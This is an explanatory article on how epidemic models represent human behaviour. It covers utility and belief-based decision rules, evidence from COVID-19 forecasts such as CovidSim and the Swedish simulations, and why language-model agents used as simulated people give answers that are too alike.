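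Economists usually have people maximise utility instead. As a simple illustration, suppose someone chooses a number of daily contacts, c, to maximise

b · ln(c) − c · p · L

where b measures how much the person values company, p is the chance of infection per contact, and L is the harm that an infection would do. The best choice is c = b/(pL), up to the person's usual number of contacts. If the risk doubles, contacts halve.

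This person calculates and looks ahead, but in the standard version doesn't care about infecting anyone else. Once the worker has caught the virus, she can't catch it again for now, so her chance of infection, p, is zero, and under the formula she goes back to work while still coughing. Modellers can add a term for harm to others, and Weston and colleagues found a few who had.

According to the Health Belief Model, a theory from psychology, whether people protect themselves depends on how likely they think they are to fall ill, how serious they think the illness would be, how well they expect the precaution to work, what stands in the way, how confident they are that they can take it, and cues such as a poster or a neighbour in a mask. *Incorporating individual health-protective decisions into disease transmission models* (Durham and Casman, 2011) turns this theory into a decision rule for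 agent-based models and applies it to facemask use in Hong Kong during the 2003 SARS epidemic.

Such a rule can score each belief as high or low and combine the scores:

odds of acting = OR₀ × OR₁^x₁ × OR₂^x₂ × …
p = odds / (1 + odds)

Here x is 1 for a high score and 0 for a low one. OR₀ is the odds when every score is low, and each other OR is the factor by which a high score multiplies the odds. This is the logit rule from the sick-pay example, written with multiplication instead of addition.

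*A novel framework for evaluating the impact of individual decision-making* (Venkatesan, Nguyen-Van-Tam and Siebers, 2019) builds on Durham and Casman's work but replaces the health beliefs with three factors from a newer theory: capability, opportunity and motivation. It examines why 35.8% of people authorised to receive antiviral drugs through England's flu service in the 2009 pandemic never collected them. In the model, capability depends on how many people nearby have recently fallen ill, which stands in for awareness of the disease. Opportunity depends on the distance to the collection point and how many others have collected their drugs, and motivation depends on how many cases end in hospital.

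A high score multiplies an agent's odds of collecting the drugs by 2.8 for capability, 4 for opportunity and 2.71 for motivation. The figure for opportunity is an assumption loosely based on an earlier study. Calibration put OR₀, the odds for an agent with three low scores, between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.2, that agent has a 17% probability of collecting the drugs. High capability raises this to 36%, high capability and motivation raise it to 60%, and three high scores raise it to 86%.

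But instead of acting with these probabilities, an agent always collects the drugs if its probability is at least 50% and never does otherwise. With OR₀ at 0.2, this means it collects them only if at least two of its scores are high. The same kind of cutoff made the best-guess rule exaggerate the effect of sick pay, although Venkatesan and colleagues soften it here by varying the parameters between agents. During the main part of the simulated outbreak, 58 to 63% of authorisations led to collection, compared with 62 to 68% in the real records. Venkatesan and colleagues describe this as validation, but they had calibrated the model to collection records from the same wave, so the match is weak evidence that the rule is right.

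*A behaviour and disease transmission model* (Ryan, Brindal and colleagues, 2024) expresses the Health Belief Model as equations for a whole population. People take up a precaution at the rate ω₁B + ω₂I + ω₃ and drop it at the rate α₁N + α₂, where B is the share of people already taking it, N is the share who aren't and I is the share infected. With the paper's parameter values and a fixed level of infection, the share taking the precaution settles at 13% when nobody is infected, 34% when 5% are infected and 49% when 10% are.

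In the simplified equations, the perceived likelihood and seriousness of illness merge into ω₂ because both scale with I. Confidence, perceived benefits and government signs merge into ω₃. Somebody who fitted these equations to data on mask-wearing therefore couldn't tell whether people doubted that masks work or found them too difficult to wear. This is a problem because Ryan and colleagues want to use the model to study interventions aimed at particular beliefs.

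### What modellers used during COVID-19

D'Agnese and colleagues found 128 published COVID-19 models with endogenous behaviour, in searches that ran until June 2024. They classify 59 as implicit, meaning that information about the epidemic changes transmission directly, and 69 as explicit, meaning that the model represents some behavioural process between that information and transmission.

| Approach | Models |
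|---|---|
| Information index | 49 |
| Information index plus government measures | 10 |
| Awareness | 39 |
| Imitation | 21 |
| Utility maximisation | 6 |
| Other | 3 |

The first two rows are the implicit models, but the division is less clear than the counts suggest. In 22 of the awareness models, "awareness" is a quantity that rises with the epidemic and fades over time, and D'Agnese and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to an information index. If those 22 were counted as implicit, the implicit models would total 81 out of 128.

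In 89% of the models, people respond to global information about the epidemic, such as national case numbers, rather than to what is happening among their own friends or colleagues. The review found no entirely new approach to modelling behaviour.

Of these models, 80% use differential equations, nine are network models and only five are agent-based. The formulas above therefore mostly describe rates at which a population changes its behaviour, even when the accompanying text is about individuals weighing up risks. Individual-level models were more common before the pandemic. In *Behavioural change models for infectious disease transmission*, Verelst, Willem and Beutels (2016) found 178 behavioural models from 2010 to 2015, 91 of which represented individuals. The two reviews chose papers by different criteria, which may explain some of the difference.

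Verelst and colleagues found that only 15% of earlier models used any real-life data, whereas 62% of the COVID-19 models did. But modellers mostly estimated the behavioural parameters from the epidemic itself, by adjusting people's caution until the simulated case numbers matched the observed ones. Different causes can produce the same case numbers, a problem called equifinality. If cases fell because of immunity or warmer weather that the model left out, the fitted parameters will overstate people's caution. Few of the studies checked their results against independent data.

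The earlier models also made little use of psychology. Weston and colleagues reviewed 42 of them, published between 2002 and 2015. Only five cited a recognised psychological theory of behaviour change, and four of those cited the Health Belief Model. All but six of the 42 used cost-benefit calculations, imitation or both.

More theory would not automatically make the agents realistic. Weston and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of the theory of planned behaviour, one of the best-known alternatives. The theory explained 39% of the variation in people's intentions, and intentions explained 27% of the variation in their behaviour. A theory like this can help a modeller choose variables, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

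In *Coupled infectious disease and behavior dynamics*, Reitenbach, Sartori and colleagues report that such models differ most in their assumptions about human behaviour, and that modellers have seldom compared these assumptions. They recommend comparing how strongly people in each model respond to a given influence, whatever the psychology behind the response. This is close to the test of conditional response. It seems a sensible way to find out which disagreements affect the epidemic, but it can't show whether the right people are responding in a model.

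### What the rules leave out

Suppose the coughing worker lives with her mother, who is having chemotherapy, and her shift is already two people short. She has duties to both her mother and her colleagues. A utility formula can include both duties, but only if the modeller has anticipated them and decided how much weight to give each. The worker may have no settled way to weigh them, and may feel guilty whether she goes to work or stays home.

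The rules also produce actions without representing the reasons for them. One worker may stay home to protect her mother, and another because she fears being hospitalized. They behave the same way until the mother moves out, which gives only the first worker a reason to return to work. Schelling's two motives for segregation raised the same difficulty.

These models represent little of what happens in a conversation. In an awareness model, talking to someone can move a person from unaware to aware with some probability, whatever they say to each other. A colleague who calls the virus a bad cold has the same effect as one who has just left intensive care, unless the modeller creates a separate category for each message. The models also don't represent people asking questions, changing the subject or talking a friend out of a bad argument.

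ABMs do slightly better with personal history. An equation-based model treats someone who became cautious yesterday the same as someone who has been cautious for a year. An agent can have a memory, and in *Cognitively-plausible reinforcement learning in epidemiological agent-based simulations*, agents decide whether to wear masks based partly on how their past decisions turned out. But the worker may be going in with a cough because her manager cut her hours the last time she called in sick. A modeller could add variables for that, her mother and the short-staffed shift, but would then need data on how much each one affects people's choices.

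## How well did epidemic models capture behaviour during COVID-19?

In March 2020, a simulation called CovidSim helped shift the British government from a policy of herd immunity to one of suppressing the virus. A group at Imperial College London had adapted it from an older model for planning against pandemic influenza. CovidSim is an ABM much like Covasim, with simulated people spread across a map according to population density.

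In CovidSim's suppression scenarios, school closures and social distancing start when weekly intensive-care admissions pass one threshold and stop when they fall below another. The simulated government reacts to the epidemic, but the user specifies how the public behaves. *The impact of a COVID-19 lockdown on work productivity* used projections from the Imperial model under two sets of assumptions. With "good" compliance, social contacts fell by 90%, and 75% of people complied with household quarantine. With "poor" compliance, the figures were 66% and 50%.

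### The audit of CovidSim

Researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań published an audit of CovidSim in 2021 and counted 940 input parameters. Using advice from the Imperial team and exploratory runs, they narrowed these to the 19 that affected the results most, gave each a range of plausible values, and ran the simulation 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

The standard deviation of the inputs averaged about 20% of their mean. In the stricter scenario, the standard deviation of predicted deaths averaged 61% of the mean, so the simulation magnified the uncertainty about threefold (the audit's headline figure is "up to 300%"). In the looser scenario, the uncertainty roughly doubled. A single run of the looser scenario reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with other plausible inputs the simulation could reach that total in under 200 days.

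Three parameters accounted for about half the variation in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one. They were the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), how much contact people still have under social distancing, and the delay before sick people start to isolate. Biologists can measure the latent period from infected patients, but the other two parameters describe behaviour, and in March 2020 nobody had seen how Britons would behave in a lockdown.

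The model had problems besides behaviour. Neither scenario's predicted range matched the UK's actual deaths well, and in both scenarios the epidemic took off too slowly, presumably because the real one had started earlier than the Imperial team thought.

### A forecast for Sweden

Sweden provides a clearer test of the behavioural assumptions, because its government relied mainly on recommendations. In April 2020, researchers there adapted the Imperial approach to simulate all ten million residents. They represented the policy of the time by keeping older students at home, cutting the outside contacts of people over 70 by 75%, and having 90% of people with symptoms stay home after a day. Other healthy adults in the model did not change their behaviour in response to news about the epidemic.

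Their median prediction under that policy was 96,000 deaths by the end of June (range 52,000 to 183,000). About 5,500 people had actually died by then. Even the strictest measures they simulated would have cut predicted deaths only to about 32,000, a third of the median prediction.

Peter Kasson, one of the modellers, acknowledged in Uppsala University's *Voluntary measures to prevent Coronavirus infection were very effective* (2020) that they had expected many more deaths, and concluded that many Swedes had taken precautions voluntarily. He and Lynn Kamerlin reran the simulation with voluntary measures included. In *Managing Coronavirus Disease 2019 Spread With Voluntary Public Health Measures* (2020), the runs closest to the recorded deaths were those in which large parts of the population isolated themselves.

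This explanation is plausible and has some independent support. Kamerlin cites studies of people's movements indicating that at least a third of the population reduced its exposure at work and elsewhere. But the death count alone couldn't have established the explanation, since a slower-spreading or less deadly virus would also have caused fewer deaths.

An equation-based model got much closer in one of its scenarios. *COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden* reports that a scenario with moderate to strong distancing matched deaths up to the end of May. Across all its scenarios, projected deaths by 1 September ranged from 5,000 to 41,000. A forecast would have required knowing in advance how much Swedes would distance themselves.

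### Forecasts with behavioural feedback

Forecasts that leave out people's reactions tend to be too high. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that one Imperial College model (not CovidSim) substantially overestimated transmission even in the first four weeks of a forecast. The suggested reason is that exponential growth seldom lasts, because people and governments respond to it.

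The best evidence on whether adding these reactions helps comes from the United States, where the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected forecasts from dozens of teams. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) analysed 490,210 predictions of weekly deaths from 61 of the teams' models. The predictions dated from April 2020 to March 2021 and covered 57 locations, with horizons of one to 20 weeks.

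For forecasts up to a few weeks ahead, statistical models that extrapolated from past data did better than most transmission models. Beyond four or five weeks, the order reversed. The best group at both short and long range was transmission models whose makers reset the number of infected people to match recent data before each forecast. Several of the more accurate models also made some allowance for changes in policy or behaviour, although the CDC collection had no standard way of recording this.

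These are correlations, and a team that resets its model carefully may be careful about other things too. So Rahmandad and colleagues built a very small model, SEIRb, to test the features separately. It has four disease states and includes the weather, but ignores age, travel, hospitals and vaccines. Transmission falls as people perceive a greater risk of death, with one delay for becoming cautious and another for relaxing.

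SEIRb was recalibrated at 46 dates, each time using only earlier data, and used to forecast deaths in 53 states and territories. It beat the median of all the models' forecasts, which is usually hard to beat. For forecasts more than five weeks ahead, it ranked second among models with enough forecasts to compare. Without the behavioural feedback, the same model did worse than most models in the CDC collection. Resetting helped only for forecasts up to about eight weeks ahead.

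This success is somewhat less impressive because Rahmandad and colleagues designed SEIRb after the event, when they knew roughly what had happened. Hindsight matters less when comparing SEIRb with and without feedback, because they had it when they built both versions.

The feedback also helps explain why a crude rule, which forecasts that deaths will stay at their latest level indefinitely, outperformed many of the CDC models. With the feedback, each infected person tends to infect about one other, so deaths stay roughly level for a while.

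*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compared three ways of adding behaviour to the same basic disease model, using the first wave in eight cities and the South African province of Gauteng. The first version used Google's records of people's movements to determine how far contacts fell. In the second, an awareness model, people joined a risk-averse group as deaths rose. The third used an information index based on recent and total deaths.

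All three versions reproduced the general shape of the waves. The version with a risk-averse group had the smallest average error in seven of the nine places, but it also had more parameters to adjust. After a correction for the extra parameters, it performed best in four places and the version with movement data performed best in five.

Gozzi and colleagues then made repeated four-week forecasts and compared them with a baseline that projected the latest figure forwards, like the crude rule above. In the table, an error score below 1 means that the forecasts were more accurate than the baseline. R₀ is the number of people that one infected person would infect if nobody were immune or taking precautions.

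| How behaviour enters the model | Median error score | Forecasts better than baseline | R₀ in London | R₀ in Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement data | 0.67 | 60% | 2.54 | 4.20 |
| Risk-averse group | 0.64 | nearly 70% | 2.77 | 1.87 |
| Formula based on deaths | 0.83 | 58% | 2.38 | 1.77 |

Real data on movement did no better than a theory of how people react, partly because movement isn't the same as risky contact. In early 2020, people in Bogotá and Gauteng began moving around less because of the global alarm, and the model with movement data showed the epidemic shrinking while actual cases and deaths were rising. To forecast with this model, Gozzi and colleagues also had to assume that movement would stay at its latest level, whereas the other two versions generate future behaviour themselves.

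Nearly all this evidence comes from equation-based models. Only one of the 61 models that Rahmandad and colleagues analysed simulated individuals, so their ranking is almost no evidence of how ABMs compare with other methods. The case for feedback should still apply to ABMs, because an ABM with fixed contact habits has the same difficulty producing a second wave as an SIR model with fixed transmission. Neither comparison addressed whether it helps to give each agent its own reaction, since both scored models on total deaths, an aggregate outcome.

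### Why a good fit doesn't identify behaviour

The last two columns of the table show a problem with calibration. Gozzi and colleagues calibrated their models by drawing parameter values at random, running each model, keeping the values whose simulated deaths came close to the recorded deaths, and repeating the process with stricter standards. This method finds values that fit, but very different combinations may fit about equally well.

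Take the SIR model and suppose that people's precautions remove a fraction q of risky contacts. The number infected then changes according to

dI/dt = β(1 − q)SI − γI

The case data depend on β and q only through the product β(1 − q). Suppose that an infection lasts ten days, so γ is 0.1 per day. In one city β is 0.4 and people have cut their contacts by 50%. In another β is 0.25 and they have cut them by 20%. In both, β(1 − q) is 0.2, and cases at first double about every seven days. If the two epidemics start with the same number of cases, their case curves are identical, so a modeller cannot distinguish the cities from case data alone.

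But the two cities would respond very differently to some policies. The table shows how many people each infected person would infect while nearly everyone is still susceptible.

| | Contagious virus, cautious public | Less contagious virus, less cautious public |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Everyone drops their precautions | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| A campaign raises the total cut in contacts to 70% | 1.2 | 0.75 |
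| A closure removes half of the remaining contacts | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After the campaign, the epidemic keeps growing in the first city and dies out in the second.

Changes in behaviour over time can help modellers separate its effect from that of the virus. In the first days of an outbreak, before anyone has reacted, the growth rate reflects the virus alone. But testing is often patchy then, and a modeller who starts later doesn't have data from those days.

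Barboza, Pasquier and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence*, met this problem with New York City's confirmed cases from June to December 2020. In their model, the cut in contacts depends on the share of people infected, p, some weeks earlier:

r(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(p − c)))

Here c is the level of infection at which people halve their contacts, and k is how sharply they respond. The combinations that fitted the data tended to pair a more contagious virus with a lower c, meaning that people reacted sooner. One can see why from the formula. When p is well above c, the contacts that remain, 1 − r(p), are close to e^(−k(p − c)), so transmission is close to

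β · e^(kc) · e^(−kp)

The data can then pin down the product β · e^(kc), but a higher β with a lower c gives the same product.

Barboza and colleagues also found that adding behaviour improved the fit less than a simpler change did. Restarting an ordinary SIR model at the beginning of each of three waves reduced the average error by 49%. Adding a behavioural response then reduced the remaining error by 23%, but it made essentially no difference on a second measure that also accounts for the model's uncertainty.

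When a model leaves out behaviour, its other parameters have to account for the effects of behaviour. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted models with and without a behavioural response to deaths to the first wave in 19 US states and Washington, DC. The models with a response fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places. Those without it gave a lower R₀ in every place, but a larger total number of infections. In a model with constant transmission, a wave can only end when enough people have become immune. Fitting such a model to a wave that ended because people were careful therefore produces a virus that spreads more slowly but infects more of the population.

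For Santiago, Gozzi and colleagues estimated R₀ at 4.20 with the version of their model that used movement data, and below 2 with the other two versions. Ignoring immunity, people would have had to cut transmission by 76% to stop the epidemic growing if the first estimate is right, but by only about 45% if either of the others is. Each version's uncertainty range was narrow (3.96 to 4.42 with movement data and 1.69 to 2.04 with a risk-averse group), and Gozzi and colleagues found no sign that parameters were unidentifiable within any one version. Someone who had run only one version would therefore have had no reason to suspect that different assumptions about behaviour would give such different estimates.

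An ABM can run into the same difficulty, since its users often calibrate both how easily the virus spreads and how much people comply. But it produces output that could help separate the two. If people avoid colleagues and strangers but can't avoid their families, a contagious virus with a cautious public will cause a larger share of infections at home than a less contagious virus with a careless public. A modeller with good contact-tracing data could check that share, which can't be worked out from total cases.

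### Comparing scenarios instead of forecasting

Many modellers would reply that forecasting was never their aim. Even the CovidSim audit notes that the Imperial team didn't claim to predict deaths in the coming months. The team's main message was that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. On this view, a model can be wrong about the number of deaths under each policy and still show which policy is better.

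*All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* (2026) reviews 536 studies published from 2020 to 2023 that simulated COVID-19 with agent-based models. Of these, 294 (55%) examined the effects of policies or health behaviour, and only nine tried to forecast the epidemic under existing conditions.

The reply holds for some comparisons. In the two-city example, a modeller who picked the wrong city would still be right about the closure, because the closure removes a share of whatever contacts remain. The warning against doing nothing was also fairly safe, since it didn't depend on whether distancing would cut contacts by 66% or 90%.

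The campaign is different, because its effect depends on how careful people already are. *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) gives a more systematic demonstration with an SIR model of 1,000 people. It applies the same control measure to 100 sets of parameters that fit the same case data about equally well, and the final size of the epidemic varies substantially between them. So a modeller can't assume that errors in the parameters will cancel out when comparing policies.

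A comparison of policies can also go wrong if the model misrepresents what people would do without them. The Swedish simulation from April 2020 estimated that the strictest measures would cut deaths to a third. That estimate depended on how people would behave without the measures, though it may have looked more reliable than the forecast of 96,000 deaths. Healthy adults under 70 in the simulation took no precautions unless a policy required it, so the modellers credited the strict measures with preventing contacts that many Swedes gave up anyway. In the revised simulation, mild rules combined with voluntary caution could do about as well as strict rules imposed late, but strict rules imposed early would have saved more lives.

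Scenario models are hard to test because nobody can observe the policies that a country didn't adopt. But one of the scenarios usually resembles what the government did, and modellers can compare that one with the data, as Kasson and Kamerlin did. Most of the 536 studies didn't report such a check. About 49% reported calibration and 35% reported validation. Only 12 described a full framework that also included checking the code and testing how sensitive the results were to the inputs. Two-thirds of the studies were presented as useful for policy or to other researchers, and 41% of those reported validation. The share of all studies reporting validation rose from 22% in 2020 to 43% in 2023.

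A scenario comparison also needs to include whatever the policy is meant to change, which for the worker with a cough might be sick pay. In a model where caution depends only on case numbers, paying people to stay home has no effect. *Behavioral change models for infectious disease transmission* (Jo, Sharbayta and Buonomo, 2026) reviewed 216 models of behaviour published from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 145 included perceived threat from the disease, but only 36 included any barrier to taking precautions, such as lost income, and 25 included social norms.

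## How does a language-model agent reach a decision?

A language-model agent is a language model with an ordinary program around it. The program keeps track of the simulated world, assembles the text that goes to the model, and turns the reply into an event. The worker with the cough, here called Dana, is again the example.

At seven in the morning, the simulator holds Dana's situation as data, including her symptoms, the day of the week and the number of cases in town. The program converts the relevant data into sentences, searches her stored memories for any that bear on the situation, and adds her persona and a list of options. The resulting prompt might look like this invented one:

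> You are Dana, aged 40. You work in a shop and live with your partner and two children. It is 7 a.m. on Tuesday and you have a light cough. About 2% of the town caught the virus last week. You remember that a colleague tested positive yesterday, and that your manager cut your hours three weeks ago after you called in sick. Do you (A) go to work, (B) stay home or (C) do something else? Give the letter, then your reason.

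The model produces a reply one token at a time:

> C. I'll wear a mask and ask to work in the stockroom, because I can't afford to lose more hours.

The program has to translate the reply into terms the simulator can represent. If the reply were B, the program could delete Dana's contacts at work for the day. For C, it might lower her chance of infecting each contact and shorten her list of contacts. If the simulator doesn't represent masks or stockrooms, the program has to count Dana as having gone to work normally, or reject the reply and send the prompt again. After updating the simulation, the program stores the day's events in Dana's memory and may include them in a later prompt.

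Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits LLM-based Human Simulation*, write this cycle as a general algorithm. Slightly simplified, it is

action = f(message, environment)
memory = update(memory, action, message)
plan = f(memory, rules)
environment = update(environment, everyone's actions)

where f is the language model. Their version also checks the actions against expert judgement, human data and the simulation's rules before the environment changes. The modeller still decides which facts go into the message and which actions the environment recognises.

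### Memory, reflection and planning

The best-known design for an agent's memory comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 with GPT-3.5. Its 25 agents accumulated far more experiences than would fit into a prompt at the time, and summarising all the experiences didn't work well. When someone asked an agent called Isabella what she was passionate about, a summary of all her experiences produced a bland answer about event collaborations and keeping her café clean.

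The program therefore stores every experience as a separate sentence, along with the time it was created and the time it was last used. This list is the memory stream. Before each decision, the program scores all the memories and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the memory, so it halves every six simulated days or slightly less. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is created, and it gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out an 8. For relevance, the language model turns the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the program measures how similar the lists are. The program then rescales each component to between 0 and 1. Park and colleagues set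 all three weights to 1.

Suppose Dana has only three memories, with importance ratings of 5, 8 and 1. Their similarities to the question of whether to go to work, invented for this example, are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague tested positive yesterday | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 2.25 |
| The manager cut her hours three weeks ago | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
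| She had toast an hour ago | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the prompt had room for only one memory, it would include the one about the colleague but not the one about the manager, and Dana would have one less reason to go in. Doubling the weight on importance would rank the manager memory first instead. The weights are therefore parameters of Dana's decision, even though they are not in the prompt.

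Agents that could only retrieve memories were poor at drawing conclusions from them. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, a student called Klaus picked the dorm neighbour he passed most often, though they had never had a real conversation. Park and colleagues therefore added a step called reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program sends the latest 100 memories to the language model and prompts it for questions that those memories could answer. The program then retrieves memories relevant to each question, prompts the model for insights, and stores those as new memories. When Klaus's memories included reflections that he and a student called Maria were both devoted to research, he picked Maria.

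Planning keeps an agent from repeating what it has already done. If the program prompts the model only for what Klaus would do at this moment, he has lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1. So the program first prompts the model for an outline of the day in five to eight parts, then breaks the parts into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At each time step, the program gives the model a description of what the agent can see and prompts it to decide whether the agent should react or continue with the plan.

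The language model also helps determine the effects of agents' actions. If Isabella is "making espresso for a customer", the program prompts the model for what happens to the coffee machine, and the machine's state changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". This saves the modeller from writing a rule for every object, but it also gives the language model control over part of the simulated world. Some agents walked into an occupied bathroom in the college dorm, apparently because dorm bathrooms usually have room for several people.

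### Believability as a test

To evaluate the design, Park and colleagues had 100 people watch a replay of an agent's life and rank five sets of interview answers by believability. One question was what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning. Four sets came from versions of the architecture, and crowdworkers wrote the fifth in the agent's voice. The table gives the results on a rating scale similar to the one used for chess players.

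| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

This is good evidence that each component made the agents more believable. But the judges compared the agents with their own idea of a plausible person. Klaus had no real counterpart whose choice could be compared with his, so the evaluation has no bearing on any of the four tests. Beating the crowdworkers doesn't mean much either, since Park and colleagues intended them only as a basic standard of competence.

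An agent can also seem believable without deciding as a person would. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, cite a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and argue that imitating how people talk is different from modelling what leads them to act. Some of Smallville's errors were easy to spot. An agent called Tom knew what he meant to discuss at Isabella's party but wasn't sure there was a party, because the program had retrieved one memory and missed the other. Another described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. But nobody watching a replay would notice if an agent went to work with a cough slightly too often.

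### Making an agent resemble someone

A demographic persona gives the model a few facts about a person, such as age, sex, race and political party, and the model fills in the rest from what its training text associates with such people. These facts may add less than one would expect. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected two-hour interviews from 1,052 US adults. The latest version of the paper uses these interviews to build agents with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. Agents with demographic personas gave the same answer as an agent with no information about the person 75% of the time, compared with 64% for agents given the person's interview and survey answers.

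Survey answers give the model information about a particular person's views. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave a model each person's exact answers to one questionnaire, then had it fill in another. With no persona, Llama 3.1 70B put 60% of its answers on the midpoint of a five-point scale and never used the second or fourth point. Lee and Wang measured variety in bits, where 0 means that all answers are identical and 2.32 means that all five are equally common. Agents without a persona scored 1.24, and real people scored 2.20. Giving the agents each person's answers to a personality questionnaire raised their score to 2.01. The standard deviation would have shown little of this problem, because answers at the two ends of the scale offset the many at the midpoint.

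Interviews add circumstances and history. A survey might record that Dana worries about infecting others, but only an interview is likely to bring up what her manager did. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, survey-based agents did better on attitudes, while interview-based agents did better on background, work, religion, class and well-being. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the test questions and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Most of the benefit came from facts like this rather than from how people talked, since bullet-point summaries worked nearly as well as the transcripts. Interviews with 80% of their content removed at random also kept most of the benefit.

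This fits a broader pattern of diminishing gains from longer personas, which *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports under several prompts and two temperatures. One reason may be that general information about a person often has little to do with a specific question. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, give the example that a personality test would hardly reveal that somebody likes jazz but dislikes cilantro. They tested how well GPT-4.1 agents could predict the way each person's answer to a question differed from the average answer. The agents accounted for 0.10% of this variation with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with a long record of the person's earlier survey answers.

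Researchers can also fine-tune the model by continuing its training on records of what people chose. *Centaur* (2024) did this with more than ten million choices from over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Each training text describes one participant's session, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the choices in it. Fine-tuning therefore adds information about how people in general respond to such tasks, and how one choice and its result affect the next. A persona can still supply information about a particular person.

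Critics suspected that models like this just continue the pattern of a participant's earlier choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested this by training 14 smaller models on the same data and then replacing the details of the tasks and their outcomes with generic placeholders. The models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned, so they had been using those details. Even so, Oh and Gobet say that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". They recommend using the models to estimate how predictable people's choices are, as a benchmark for proper theories.

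Fine-tuning has mixed effects on the spread of answers. In one of Ahn and colleagues' comparisons, it raised the spread from 63% of the human figure to 93%, but the answers then carried less information about what distinguished each person. In the interview study, fine-tuned models gave nearly everyone the same answer in economic games, yet their average error was lower than that of the agents without fine-tuning. A typical answer is rarely far off, so training for accuracy can favour it, much as the best-guess rule for sick workers gave everyone in a group the same action.

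### Why the answers are too alike

Simulated respondents often vary too little, both within groups and overall. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarises several studies that found this, and that also found answers too consistent from one question to the next. With Claude Opus 5.5, the standard deviation of answers was 70% of the human figure for demographic personas and 87% for personas with survey and interview data. But in the same study, the older GPT-4o lost little spread with demographic personas.

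Raising the sampling temperature makes each agent's decisions more random, but it cannot make some agents always stay home and others never do so. If all the agents receive the same prompt and each decision is a separate draw, they differ from one another at most about as much as the sick workers did under the earlier one-coin rule, which gave about a third of the spread of fixed habits. For lasting differences between agents, the prompts would have to differ or include what each agent did last time.

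Temperature also affects the average, as in the earlier yes-or-no example. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports the same side effect in simulated surveys, where temperatures below the default made the average answers less accurate. In Lee and Wang's tests, all three models reproduced the relationships between people's answers less well as the temperature rose above the default.

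Temperature has little effect when a model puts nearly all the probability on one answer. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes a rating task in which a language model, at the ordinary temperature of 1, gave the maximum rating every time a sentence contained the word "only". Its answers on a sample of items stayed almost the same at every temperature from 0 to 2.

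Part of the reason why probability ends up on one answer is the way companies train their models. Once a model can predict text, developers train it further to produce replies that people like. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a scoring system learns from their choices to give each reply y a score r(y). The developers then adjust the model to maximise

average r(y) − β × (distance from the original model)

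where the second term is a penalty that stops the model from changing too much. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what this does when raters disagree. If a share p of them prefer reply y to reply y′, the scores differ by the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The best possible model under this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r(y)/β), so

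new odds of y over y′ = original odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose the original model was equally likely to have a sick worker stay home or go in, and 80% of raters preferred the reply in which she stays home, which is odds of four to one. With β at 0.1, the new odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million, to one, and the worker stays home 99.9999% of the time. With the same β, a 55% majority would become 88%.

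In the 2009 survey of employees with a flu-like illness, only about half missed work. The raters' preferences needn't match that figure, because raters judge which reply is better, not what a worker would probably do. Trained models don't give everyone the same answer, because the formula describes the endpoint of ideal training and a different persona can change which reply scores well. But the formula does explain why agents with similar prompts can be much more alike than the people they represent.

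It also explains why temperature is a poor remedy. At a temperature of 2, the odds of a million to one would fall to about a thousand to one, and the worker would still stay home 99.9% of the time. Getting back to four to one would take a temperature of 10. That might be feasible if the software allowed only two answers, but in free text it would make every word nearly as likely as every other. Slocum and colleagues show a short story that was already breaking down into fragments of computer code at a temperature of 1.4.

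Their solution is to train with a separate reward for variety, which can in theory keep the raters' proportions at 80 to 20. In practice, they found that a setting between this and ordinary training worked best, because quality fell when variety was too high. Removing the penalty would reduce variety further. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the mathematical result that, without the penalty, the model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply.

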